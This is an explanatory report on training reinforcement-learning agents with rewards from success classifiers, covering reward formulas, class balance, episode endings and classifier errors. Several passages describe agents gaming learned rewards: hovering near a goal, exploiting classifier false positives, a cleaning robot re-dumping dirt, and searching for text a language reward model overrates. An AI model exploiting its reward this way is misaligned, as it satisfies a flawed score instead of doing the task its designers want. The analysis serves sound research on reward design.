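# Learning a reward from success and failure labels: goal classifiers, contrastive rewards and offline relabelling

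## What does it mean to learn a reward from success and failure labels?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical score called the reward. Usually an engineer writes a formula for the reward or fits a sensor that measures it. The reward can also be learned from human judgements. A person labels outcomes or whole attempts as successes or failures, and a model called a success classifier (or goal classifier) learns to predict these outcome labels. The model's output, called a learned reward, then serves as the agent's reward.

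Mu and Su (2023), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations*, describe two ways to train an agent from success and failure labels. In the first, a classifier trained on the labels scores the agent while it practises. In the second, called offline relabelling, the learned reward function annotates stored attempts, and the agent learns from those alone. The first approach is now common in robotics. *PAKT* (2026), for example, uses a separate classifier of wrist-camera images for each of four assembly tasks, including inserting a peg and seating a memory module, and gives the robot a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's success score exceeds 0.85.

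### The vocabulary, on one physical task

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), Singh, Yang and colleagues taught a robot arm to put a book into an empty slot on a shelf using only camera images. This section uses their task to introduce the standard terms.

The *state* is the agent's situation at one moment, here a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels. (Strictly, an image is an observation and may miss part of the true state, such as whatever the gripper hides. Much of the literature ignores the difference when it does no harm.) The *action* is what the agent does next, here a commanded motion of the end of the arm. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action given the state, here a neural network. Running the policy from a starting position produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. One complete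 attempt is an *episode*.

At each step t the agent receives a reward rₜ. The *return* adds up the rewards from some step onward, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting therefore favours finishing sooner. The *value* of a state is the expected return from following a given policy from there. A state with a book halfway into a slot has a high value, and one with the book dangling over the far end of the table has a low value, even if neither state earns any reward itself.

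Reward and value are easy to confuse, particularly when the reward is *sparse*, meaning zero except when the agent completes the task. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) define the reward as 1 when the agent first completes the task and 0 at every other point in the episode. Without discounting, the return of an attempt is therefore either 1 or 0, and the value of a state is the probability that the policy will succeed from it.

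Maximising a sparse reward means completing the task, but learning from one is slow. The bookshelf robot practised for about 19,000 steps, or three hours. If it had been rewarded only when the book stood in a slot, nearly all of those steps would have given zero reward, and the learning algorithm would have had to work out which early movements led to the rare successes. This is the credit assignment problem, which Tsao and colleagues blame for slow or failed improvement both in robot control and in training language models on problems with checkable answers.

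### Why people judge more easily than they program

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a common division of labour in which the reward function defines what the agent should do and the learning algorithm determines how. Defining what a robot should do is often harder than it sounds when the robot sees only pixels.

To write the bookshelf reward by hand, you would need a program that takes an array of about 21,000 numbers, finds the book, the shelf and the gaps in it, and decides whether the book now stands in one of the gaps. That amounts to building a vision system for this one task, which is the work that learning directly from images was meant to avoid. The alternative is extra hardware, with a different instrument for each new task. Singh and colleagues list earlier projects that used thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion capture to follow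 objects and accelerometers to read the position of a door.

Cruder formulas tend to reward the wrong thing. The same team tried one on a second task, draping a cloth over a box. They rewarded the arm for reducing the distance between its gripper and a target position. The gripper moved in a straight line to the target, but the cloth did not end up draped over the box. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats an older textbook example of the same fault, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for picking up dirt can earn a lot of reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

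A person can more easily judge the finished shelf or cloth. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot folding a pile of clothes. It is unclear how to score each movement of the arms, but anyone can check at the end whether the clothes are folded. Yes-or-no judgements also work for goals that no single picture captures. In the robot experiment, the shelf had several empty slots, any of which was acceptable. A reward for resembling one goal photograph would send the arm to the same slot from every starting position, whereas a classifier trained on examples of each slot let the robot use the nearest one, which it usually did.

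A training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, too many for people to label. For the bookshelf task, the user supplied 80 pictures of success at the start and answered 75 questions during practice. The questions covered about 0.4 per cent of the steps, and the classifier supplied the reward for the rest. The agent therefore optimises the classifier's predictions about states that nobody judged, and it can settle on behaviour that scores well without doing the task, which is called exploitation.

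### What exactly the person marks

Papers in this area all speak of learning from success, but they ask for rather different things from the person.

The least demanding form of supervision asks a person only for examples of success. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, suggests photographs of a glass holding the right amount of wine, or of a properly set table. Fu and colleagues designed their method for this kind of supervision and stress that the person only has to show the outcome, not know how to achieve it. But a classifier can't learn from positive examples alone, and the choice of where to get contrasting examples matters a good deal.

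*Marks on final states* include failures as well as successes. A person looks at the state in which an attempt ended and labels it one or the other. The bookshelf robot used a similar kind of label when it showed its user an image from its recent experience and the user said whether the task was complete. Each mark applies only to the state shown, not to the movements that led to it.

*Marks on whole trajectories* attach one bit to an entire attempt. The difference from marking the final state looks slight, but a trajectory can fail for reasons that its last frame doesn't show, say because the arm struck the shelf on the way in. Chatterji and colleagues accordingly do not assume that the mark breaks down into rewards for single steps. In their model each trajectory τ has a list of numerical features φ(τ), and the probability of a success mark is

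P(y = 1 | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·φ(τ)))

where the learner does not know the weights w. They prove that an agent can still learn. Over N episodes its total shortfall against the best possible policy grows only in proportion to √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof needs finitely many states and actions, and it needs the logistic formula to be true, so it shows that one bit per episode can suffice and doesn't promise that it will for a robot with a camera. Practical work has taken up the same kind of label. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) each attempt provides a binary success label at its end and no other feedback.

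Annotators can also label every time step, which takes more work. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) compared labelling each step with labelling whole episodes. The step-by-step labels could help when there were only 20 to 50 demonstrations of the desired behaviour, but they were unnecessary when there were 200 to 300.

The last case is *a few demonstrations plus a large store of unmarked attempts*. Treating the unmarked attempts as failures is risky because some may be successes. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) shows this with 8,000 recorded episodes for each of four simulated robot tasks. About a quarter of the episodes were successful, but the team kept only between 161 and 298 per task as demonstrations and discarded the labels on the rest. This left well over a thousand successes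 per task unmarked, all of which would be mislabelled by a classifier that learned to call every unmarked attempt a failure.

### Two neighbouring kinds of supervision

A full *expert demonstration* records the states and actions of someone who can already do the task. An agent can copy the actions directly, which is called *behaviour cloning*, or infer a reward function from the expert's behaviour, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of recordings of drivers merging onto a freeway, from which a program might infer how drivers weigh safety against speed.

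A well-known weakness of inferring a reward from behaviour is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including the useless one that is zero everywhere, under which all policies are equally good. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the problem as ill-posed for this reason. Outcome labels rule out some candidates, including the zero reward, which cannot separate a success from a failure, but many step-by-step rewards remain compatible with the same set of successes and failures. Labels also take less effort to provide than demonstrations. To demonstrate the bookshelf task, a person would have to steer the arm by hand or by remote control, and the robot would then have less opportunity to find its own way of doing it.

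*Pairwise preferences* are the other closely related form of feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two one- or two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. They then fitted a reward function to the answers, treating the clip with the higher total reward as more likely to be chosen. In their main experiments on simulated robots, people answered 700 of these questions per task.

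Chatterji and colleagues call a single success mark a weaker form of feedback than a preference. It seems weaker only in that it can't rank two failures when one came closer to success, as a preference can. A success mark also shows that an attempt was good enough, which no number of comparisons can establish. According to Singh and colleagues, marks have a practical advantage too, because all the attempts may be equally bad early in training, which makes them hard for people to compare.

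### How the model and the agent learn

Most success classifiers learn by minimising *binary cross-entropy*, a penalty that compares the predicted probability of success p with the actual label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

When the classifier gives p = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 if the attempt succeeded and about 2.3 if it failed. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples, and confident mistakes raise that average the most.

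Levine and colleagues compare three ways an agent can learn from data. In classic *online* reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, the algorithm updates the policy from that new experience, and the cycle repeats. *Off-policy* learning can also use experience from other policies, typically earlier versions of the agent's own, stored in a replay buffer. The agent usually keeps collecting new attempts too, as the bookshelf robot did. In *offline* learning the data set is fixed, and the agent doesn't interact with the shelf until training is finished. Some authors use these terms loosely. This report follows *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which reserves "offline" for learning with no further data collection.

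For a learned reward, it matters whether the agent keeps practising or is purely offline, with only the log to learn from. An agent that keeps practising produces new states, some of them unlike anything the classifier saw in training, and a person can look at those states and correct the labels.

### Ten logged attempts

We can compare methods by hand on a small invented data set. An agent moves through a building with five places: start, hall, doorway, ledge and goal. The state is the agent's current place, and the log holds ten attempts of four steps each. Four attempts succeed, all following the route *start, hall, doorway, goal*. The other six fail, all following the route *start, hall, ledge, ledge*. The visit counts over the whole log are as follows.

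| Place | Visits in the 4 successes | Visits in the 6 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 6 |
| Hall | 4 | 6 |
| Doorway | 4 | 0 |
| Ledge | 0 | 12 |
| Goal | 4 | 0 |

How much of this table a method can use depends on the labels. If a person supplies only examples of success, the method has four pictures of the goal and no failures. Labels on final states give four positives at the goal and six negatives at the ledge, but leave the start, the hall and the doorway unlabelled. Labels on whole trajectories cover all forty visits, but the start and the hall are then each labelled as both success and failure. If one successful attempt serves as a demonstration and the other nine are unlabelled, a careless method would count the three remaining successes as failures.

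An engineer would program a sparse reward here of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, but a learned reward doesn't have to match it. The doorway appears only in successes, although the task is not complete there. The ledge appears only in failures, and the hall is the last place that all ten attempts share. What reward should each of the five places receive?

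## How is a success classifier trained and turned into a reward?

A classifier trained on the final states of the ten attempts should score the goal near 1 and the ledge near 0. Its scores for the start, the hall and the doorway are harder to predict, because nobody labelled those places. The agent's reward also depends on the formula used to compute it from the classifier's probability, and several common formulas encourage the agent to loiter or give up.

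### The basic recipe

Singh and colleagues summarise the procedure in two lines of pseudocode. The designer first collects labelled states (sₙ, yₙ) and trains a classifier to minimise the total loss, usually cross-entropy, between its predictions and the labels. The designer then freezes the classifier and runs reinforcement learning, with the reward at every step computed from the classifier's output for the state the agent has reached. The rest of the learning algorithm is unchanged.

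Most of the human effort goes into producing the labelled states. *Reward-Based Environment States for Robot Manipulation Policy Learning* (2021) describes a classifier for a robot hand that had to grasp a cube. The classifier was trained on 6,400 images from ten sessions, each with 200 pictures of the cube in the hand and 440 of the cube outside it. Failures outnumber successes because the robot is more likely to encounter them.

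Designers usually build the classifier on a pretrained image-recognition network, so they only need the labels to train it to tell success from failure. *PAKT* keeps the weights of a pretrained ResNet-10 fixed and trains a few more layers that turn its features into a success score. Assembly tasks can't share a classifier because success looks too different from one task to the next.

Classifier rewards can work well on real robots. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) used them for two tasks in *SERL*, a software package for training real robots. Training took 31 minutes for pressing a cable into a clip and 105 minutes for moving an object between two bins, which included training a second policy to move it back. Both tasks succeeded in all 100 test trials. Training for each task started with 20 human demonstrations, which probably helped to keep the robot near the kinds of state its classifier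 had seen.

### What the classifier's output measures

Suppose the successes come from a distribution P and the failures from a distribution Q, with equal numbers of each. P(s) is then the share of success examples that show state s, and Q(s) is the same for failures. If the classifier outputs D(s), the average loss from state s is proportional to

−[P(s) log D(s) + Q(s) log(1 − D(s))]

A flexible enough classifier can choose D(s) separately for each state. Setting the derivative to zero gives P(s)/D(s) = Q(s)/(1 − D(s)), and therefore

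D*(s) = P(s) / (P(s) + Q(s))

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved this result for a classifier that tells real images from generated ones. Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives

D*(s) / (1 − D*(s)) = P(s) / Q(s)

The left side is the classifier's odds of success. The right side is the *density ratio*, or how many times more common the state is among the successes than among the failures. A state that makes up 8 per cent of the successes and 2 per cent of the failures has a density ratio of 4 and a score of 0.8. The logarithm of the odds is the *logit*, the raw number that the network converts into a probability. A well-trained classifier's logit therefore estimates the logarithm of the density ratio.

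Real training sets are rarely balanced. If successes make up a fraction π of the examples, the same derivation gives

odds = π/(1 − π) × P(s)/Q(s)

In the cube-grasping data π is 200/640, or about 0.31, which multiplies all the odds by 0.45 compared with balanced classes. This difference in class balance alone lowers the score of the state with a density ratio of 4 from 0.8 to 0.65. It also changes the density ratio needed to pass any fixed threshold. To score above 0.85, a state needs a ratio of about 5.7 with balanced classes and about 12.5 with the cube-grasping mix.

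The correction is simple if the designer knows the mix. *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications* (2016) recovers the density ratio by multiplying the odds by (1 − π)/π. *E-valuator* (2025) makes the same adjustment when it monitors AI agents during a task, comparing how likely the record so far is among successful runs and among failed ones. Its classifiers are logistic regressions, and a few hundred labelled runs were enough to train them. Robot classifiers seldom include the correction, perhaps because designers already tune the threshold by trial and error.

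In the ten attempts, every success ends at the goal and every failure ends at the ledge, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0) = 1 for the goal and 0/(0 + 1) = 0 for the ledge, whatever the class mix. It gives 0/0, which is undefined, for the start, the hall and the doorway, because they never appear among the labelled states. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their classifier doesn't need to be defined where neither distribution has any examples.

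That doesn't matter in a proof, but the agent has to walk through the hall and the doorway, and a neural network will score any image. If the goal is visible from the doorway, the network might score the doorway 0.6. If the hall looks like the ledge, it might score the hall 0.01. The training labels don't rule out either score. Tsao and colleagues avoid this by training on every state in successful and failed episodes, so the doorway has a label too.

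The examples below assume that the network scores the start, the hall and the ledge 0.01, the doorway 0.6 and the goal 0.99.

### Five ways to turn a probability into a reward

The table shows what five common formulas pay for one step in a state that the classifier scores p, using natural logarithms.

| Reward for one step | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | Never negative |
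| p if above 0.85, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | Never negative |
| log p | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | Never positive |
| Log-odds: log p − log(1 − p) | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | Either |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | Never negative |

The cube-grasping robot received p itself as its reward. This is the simplest choice, but it gives little guidance far from the goal. Moving from a state scored 0.0001 to one scored 0.001 raises the reward per step by only 0.0009. Under log p, the increase is 2.3. Singh and colleagues give this as a practical reason for using log p, since log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent approaches the goal. This smooth rise isn't guaranteed, because training does little to correct errors among such small probabilities. For a state labelled as a failure, the cross-entropy loss is about equal to p when p is small, so changing p from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowers the loss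 by only about 0.0009.

A threshold can keep doubtful scores from producing a reward. Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, found that p worked reasonably well as a reward but that their network was not always well calibrated. (In a calibrated classifier, about 70 per cent of the states that score 0.7 are successes.) They therefore set the reward to zero below a threshold and to p above it, and chose the threshold by cross-validation on a separate set of tasks. The doorway's score of 0.6 would give zero reward under the 0.85 threshold in the table.

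A threshold also removes any reward for getting closer, which brings back the credit assignment problem of sparse rewards. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) accepted this in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, where the classifiers give a reward only on completion. But each robot also has 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person can take over the controls during practice to correct it. With that help, the robots reached near-perfect success rates on almost all tasks after 1 to 2.5 hours of training. A designer without demonstrations or corrections has more reason to choose a graded reward such as log p.

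The log-odds reward equals the log density ratio plus a constant that depends on the ratio of success to failure examples. The cube-grasping data has more failures than successes, which makes the constant −0.79 and unintentionally adds a penalty of 0.79 at every step.

The formula −log(1 − p) has the opposite shape to log p. It is nearly flat at low scores and rises without limit as p approaches 1, so raising a score from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the reward. With a frozen success classifier, this gives the policy a strong incentive to find states that the classifier scores higher than real successes.

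Both of these formulas are standard in *adversarial imitation learning*, in which a classifier learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's and keeps retraining as the agent improves. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) splits such methods into two stages, estimating the density ratio and assigning a reward to it. Not every reward assignment suits a success classifier. For example, the paper lists one from a method named FAIRL, which sets the reward to −ℓ·exp(ℓ), where ℓ is the logit. In imitation, a large ℓ means that the agent visits a state far less often than the expert does. With a frozen success classifier, the same formula would give the agent a reward of about −455 for reaching a goal scored 0.99.

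### How the sign changes the length of an episode

When an episode ends, the agent stops receiving rewards, which amounts to a reward of zero for every later step. The agent therefore has a reason to end the episode early if all other rewards are negative, and to prolong it if they are all positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how strongly this affects adversarial imitation. Success classifiers can create the same incentives, which depend only on the signs of the rewards.

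If reaching the goal ends the episode, an agent that receives p as its reward at each step can collect more by standing next to the goal than by reaching it, even when the classifier scores the goal correctly. Hovering for 20 steps at the doorway, where p is 0.6, collects 12. Finishing in five steps collects at most 5, because p can't exceed 1. Discounting at γ = 0.99 only lowers the hovering total to 10.9.

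Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states. An expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the moves on each route, so the best classifier of expert against agent scores it 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2. The last move makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the other agent's, so it scores 2/3. The backward move scores 0 because the expert never makes it. If the reward is −log(1 − p), where p is the score, these moves receive 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the total is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, so the agent gets more reward by going back to state 1 before it reaches the goal.

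Negative rewards have the opposite effect, because they can make ending the episode early better than reaching the goal. Suppose the route to the goal needs ten steps through places scored 0.01. With log p as the reward, those steps total about −46. If falling off the ledge ends the episode, an agent that takes two such steps and then falls gets only about −9. Log-odds can have either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues point out that early in imitation training the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behaviour from the expert's. Most rewards are then negative, so agents commonly learn to finish early instead of imitating the expert.

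They also measured how much a reward with a helpful sign can achieve on its own. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls over. They gave it a classifier that always output 0.5, which under −log(1 − p) gives a constant reward of 0.69 per step. The robot still learned to score about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score. On simulated arm tasks, where the goal was to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

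A much larger study supports this explanation. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. In five of the tasks, episode length varied and longer episodes went with better behaviour. On those, −log(1 − p) performed much better than the alternatives, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers corrected for episode endings. Much of its apparent strength seems to have come from rewarding the robot for staying upright. This may also be why Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, found that the positive logarithmic reward works well on typical control tasks, while the supposedly unbiased log-odds suits only particular kinds.

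Kostrikov and colleagues correct the problem by treating the end of an episode as a move into an *absorbing state*, which the agent never leaves, and letting the classifier learn a score for that state too. Ending an episode then becomes attractive only if the expert's episodes end in the same way. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that the existing formulas fail on tasks with several possible endings, and proposes a new one. Our building would be such a task if both the goal and the ledge ended the episode.

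A simpler option with a frozen success classifier is to make all episodes the same length. If every episode lasts 20 steps, an agent that reaches the goal on its fifth step and stays there collects a total reward of about 16, which is more than it would get by hovering at the doorway. Equal lengths also mean that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices, so it doesn't matter whether the rewards are positive or negative.

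Alternatively, the classifier can end the episode. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, marks an attempt as a success and stops it when its success probability for the latest step exceeds 0.6. Otherwise the attempt runs until a limit of 240 steps. If the agent receives only a single reward, when the attempt is marked a success, it gains nothing by hovering below the threshold. But a false positive then ends the attempt as well as rewarding it, so the agent can't go on to find the real goal.

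Researchers have also searched for better formulas automatically. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose 200 reward formulas and tested each by training agents on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders. Rewritten in terms of p, the winner is

r = p³ / (p² + (1 − p)²)

This formula gives a reward of almost 0 at p = 0.01, 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.99 at p = 0.99, so it behaves like a soft threshold. It beat the best standard formula by 12.5 per cent in normalised score on that game and did better on most measures across the other games and simulated robots. The paper suggests that it works because its values stay between 0 and 1 and it ignores poor behaviour. But it does not remove the incentive to hover. An agent at the doorway, where p = 0.6, would still receive 0.42 per step, or 8.3 over 20 steps.

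### Reading log p as the probability of an event

The formula log p also has a theoretical justification. Fu and colleagues define a yes-or-no variable eₜ that equals 1 if the desired event occurs at step t, for example if the book is standing in the slot. The classifier supplies the probability pₜ of that event given the current state and action. If the reward is log pₜ, the total reward for a trajectory of T steps is

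log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T = log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)

This is the logarithm of the probability that the event occurs at *every* step. Reinforcement learning then becomes the problem of inferring which actions probably led to the event, given that it happened. This approach is called *control as inference*.

Fu and colleagues call the requirement that the event happen at every step the ALL query. It suits tasks such as staying balanced on a unicycle or keeping a car from crashing. It is an odd thing to ask of a robot that shelves a book, because the book can't be on the shelf while the robot is still carrying it there. The ANY query asks for the event to happen at least once, which has probability

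1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_T)

(A third query, AT, requires the event at one chosen time, such as the end of the episode.) With the scores assumed above, the probability for the successful route through the building is about 0.00006 under ALL and 0.996 under ANY. For the failed route, it is 0.00000001 under ALL and 0.04 under ANY. The successful route scores higher under both queries, but only its ANY probability resembles a chance of success.

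To learn from these queries, an algorithm needs a *backup equation*, a rule for computing the value of the present step from the values of the steps that can follow. Let p be the event's probability for the present state s and action a, let s′ be the next state, and let E be the average over possible next states. Then the two equations are

ALL: Q(s, a) = log p + log E[exp V(s′)]

ANY: Q(s, a) = log( p + (1 − p) · E[exp V(s′)] )

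In both cases V(s) = log ∫ exp Q(s, a) da, which combines the values of all the available actions and gives most weight to the best. Without the logarithms, the ALL equation multiplies the probability that the event happens now by the probability that it keeps happening later. The ANY equation adds the probability p that the event happens now to the probability that it doesn't happen now but happens later. If p can only be 0 or 1, ANY reduces to the usual setup, where the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and the episode ends.

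Fu and colleagues warn that the equations are too optimistic when actions have uncertain results. If an action leads half the time to certain success and half the time to certain failure, the term log E[exp V] is log 0.5 = −0.69, only slightly worse than the 0 for a sure success, whereas the average of V would be minus infinity. An agent that follows the equations directly takes too many risks, so Fu and colleagues also derive a version for training that does not assume favourable outcomes.

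ANY has another weakness when the probabilities come from a trained classifier. It treats each step as an independent chance for the event to occur, but if the classifier misjudges a state, it makes the same error on every visit. For example, an agent that passes through the start and the hall and then spends seven steps at the doorway gets an ANY probability of 0.998, although repeated visits don't make the doorway a success. Walking to the goal and ending the episode gets only 0.996. ANY still expresses the designer's intention better than a sum of log p, but it doesn't protect the agent from an incorrect classifier score.

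The probability that a state *is* a success also differs from the probability that it will *lead* to one. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* rewards each step with the second probability, defined as the expected final label given the attempt so far. In the ten logged attempts, the hall has zero probability of being the goal, but four of the ten visits to the hall led to the goal, so this reward would be 0.4.

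Fu and colleagues tested the queries on two simulated tasks, using hand-written event probabilities that shrink with distance from a target. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner had to reach a target position, and in Lobber, a robot arm had to throw a block to one. They ran five trials of each.

| Task | Query | Average distance | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | ANY | 1.35 | 0.97 |
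| HalfCheetah | ALL | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| Lobber | ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Lobber | ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |

The average distances were nearly the same, but the ANY agents got closer to the target at their best moment. The equations predict this, because an ALL agent is penalized for every step away from the target, while an ANY agent can take some bad steps to reach one very good one.

The evidence is fairly thin. The Lobber difference of 0.11 is smaller than the reported spread of about 0.2 on each figure. For HalfCheetah, the reported minimum under ALL exceeds the average, which is impossible over the same steps, so either the two columns measure different things or one of them contains an error. The same team also learned the event probabilities from examples using VICE, a method that keeps retraining the classifier during practice. In those tests, the choice of query hardly affected the final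 distance to the goal, which was 0.20 under ALL and 0.23 under ANY in a maze, and 0.64 under ALL and 0.62 under ANY for a four-legged walker.

The choice of criterion still matters when defining success. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a video-and-language model, uses an ANY criterion in testing, so an episode counts as successful if the condition holds at any timestep, even if the robot lifts an object only briefly. Someone who wants a book to stay on a shelf needs an AT criterion for the end of the episode.

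### Learning a new goal from five pictures

The basic recipe needs a new set of labels for every task. Xie and colleagues reduced this set to five pictures of success and no failures by reusing labels from many earlier tasks. Their approach is a form of *meta-learning*, which trains a model on many small learning problems so that it can learn the next one from very little data.

The method searches for a good set of starting parameters θ for the classifier. For each training task it takes a few successes and makes one small correction to the parameters:

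θ′ = θ − α∇L(successes; θ)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, ∇L is the direction in which it rises fastest, and α sets the size of the correction. The method then measures the corrected classifier's loss on other images from the same task, including failures, and adjusts θ to reduce this loss across all the training tasks. A correction based only on successes would normally push a classifier towards labelling everything a success. Mislabelling the failures increases the loss, so training favours a θ from which the correction teaches the classifier what distinguishes the task's goal.

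Training still takes considerable labelling. For arranging pairs of objects on a table, the training data covered 122 tasks, each a relation such as "the first object is left of the second", with roughly 25 successes and 45 failures per task. The team placed the robot's arm at random in every picture so that the classifier would learn to ignore it. Once trained, the classifier can learn a new relation from five pictures, and a robot can do a longer job by using several such classifiers in order.

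Xie and colleagues compared their rewards with two simpler ones, which measure how closely the current image resembles the nearest of the five examples. One compares pixels directly, and the other compares compressed versions of the images produced by a network called an autoencoder. In a simulated rope-shaping task, the median distance from the desired shape over 30 test tasks was 0.27 with the learned classifier, 0.54 with pixels and 0.59 with the autoencoder. It was 0.16 with a reward computed from the rope's true position. In a navigation task, human judges counted 77.8 per cent of trials as successful with the classifier, against 33 and 44 per cent with the two simpler rewards.

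On a real robot, about half of the failures in single arrangement tasks came from the planner, which chose actions by predicting future video frames. The most common failure overall involved unfamiliar objects elsewhere in the scene. On most of the tasks where a rope ended up in a poor shape, however, the learning algorithm had maximised the classifier's reward, so the agent was exploiting the classifier's mistakes.

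## Why can an accurate classifier still be a bad reward?

Exploitation like that in the rope-shaping task can happen even with a very accurate classifier. Accuracy is an average over a set of test examples, and an agent in training moves away from those examples towards whatever the classifier scores highest. The argument has four steps:

1. Labels determine the classifier's output only on and near the labelled examples.
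2. Training changes the policy, which changes the states that occur.
3. Training moves the policy towards states with high scores, whether or not the scores are right.
4. The agent therefore seeks out false positives, and mostly just avoids false negatives (successes that the classifier scores as failures).

### How an agent finds the mistakes

The hall is unlabelled in the ten logged attempts. The network may happen to score it sensibly, but training would not correct a bad score. Singh and colleagues say that the amount of exploitation depends strongly on how the designer supplies failure examples, and that only examples covering the whole state space can prevent it. Full coverage would leave no unlabelled states to exploit. A designer can label all five places in the building, but not every image a robot's camera might produce.

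Christiano and colleagues tested reward learning with feedback collected only at the start of training. A program with access to the true reward, rather than a person, compared examples of the agents' behaviour. The agents did poorly because they later reached situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events. Success labels would have the same gap as these comparisons if they were collected only at the start.

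Learning algorithms are designed to seek high scores, so the third step is hard to dispute. In describing SERL, Luo and colleagues warn that an agent maximising log p can discover "adversarial" states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. However, the agent may not find the worst of these states. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the behaviour an algorithm discovers also depends on its search procedure and budget.

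Some errors in a reward are so improbable that an agent is practically unable to find them. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, used an automated search to find text that a language reward model scored highly. Llama 2-chat gave the highest-scoring text they found a probability of roughly e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so an agent that learns from its own attempts would almost certainly never produce it.

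False positives usually harm training more than false negatives. If the classifier rejects one good way of shelving a book, the robot can use another, unless no other is within reach. But when the classifier accepts a bad way, the robot can settle on it permanently. Singh and colleagues therefore attribute exploitation of the classifier to false positives.

A failure can also slow learning without outscoring the real successes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that this can happen when a bad output has a mediocre score that is still above the agent's current average. The policy then stalls near the bad output. For example, an agent could stall near a doorway scored 0.6 even though the goal scores 0.99.

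### Five successes among 10,000 outcomes

Suppose an agent can bring about 10,000 outcomes, of which five are successes. The classifier accepts all five, but it also accepts 100 of the 9,995 failures. It classifies 9,900 outcomes correctly, so its accuracy is 99 per cent.

An agent that picks an accepted outcome at random succeeds 5 times in 105, or 4.8 per cent of the time. This figure is the classifier's *precision*, the share of accepted outcomes that are real successes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that when a language model has unlimited tries to generate an answer that a verifier accepts, the accuracy of the accepted answers converges to the verifier's precision.

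Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the result for a limited number of tries. Let s be the probability that the classifier accepts a given attempt, and a the probability that the attempt is both accepted and correct. If the agent makes N independent attempts and submits a random one of those accepted, then

probability of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

If each attempt produces one of the 10,000 outcomes at random, a is 0.0005 and s is 0.0105. The table compares this classifier with a perfect one.

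| Attempts | Success with a perfect classifier | Success with the 99 per cent classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 4.8% |

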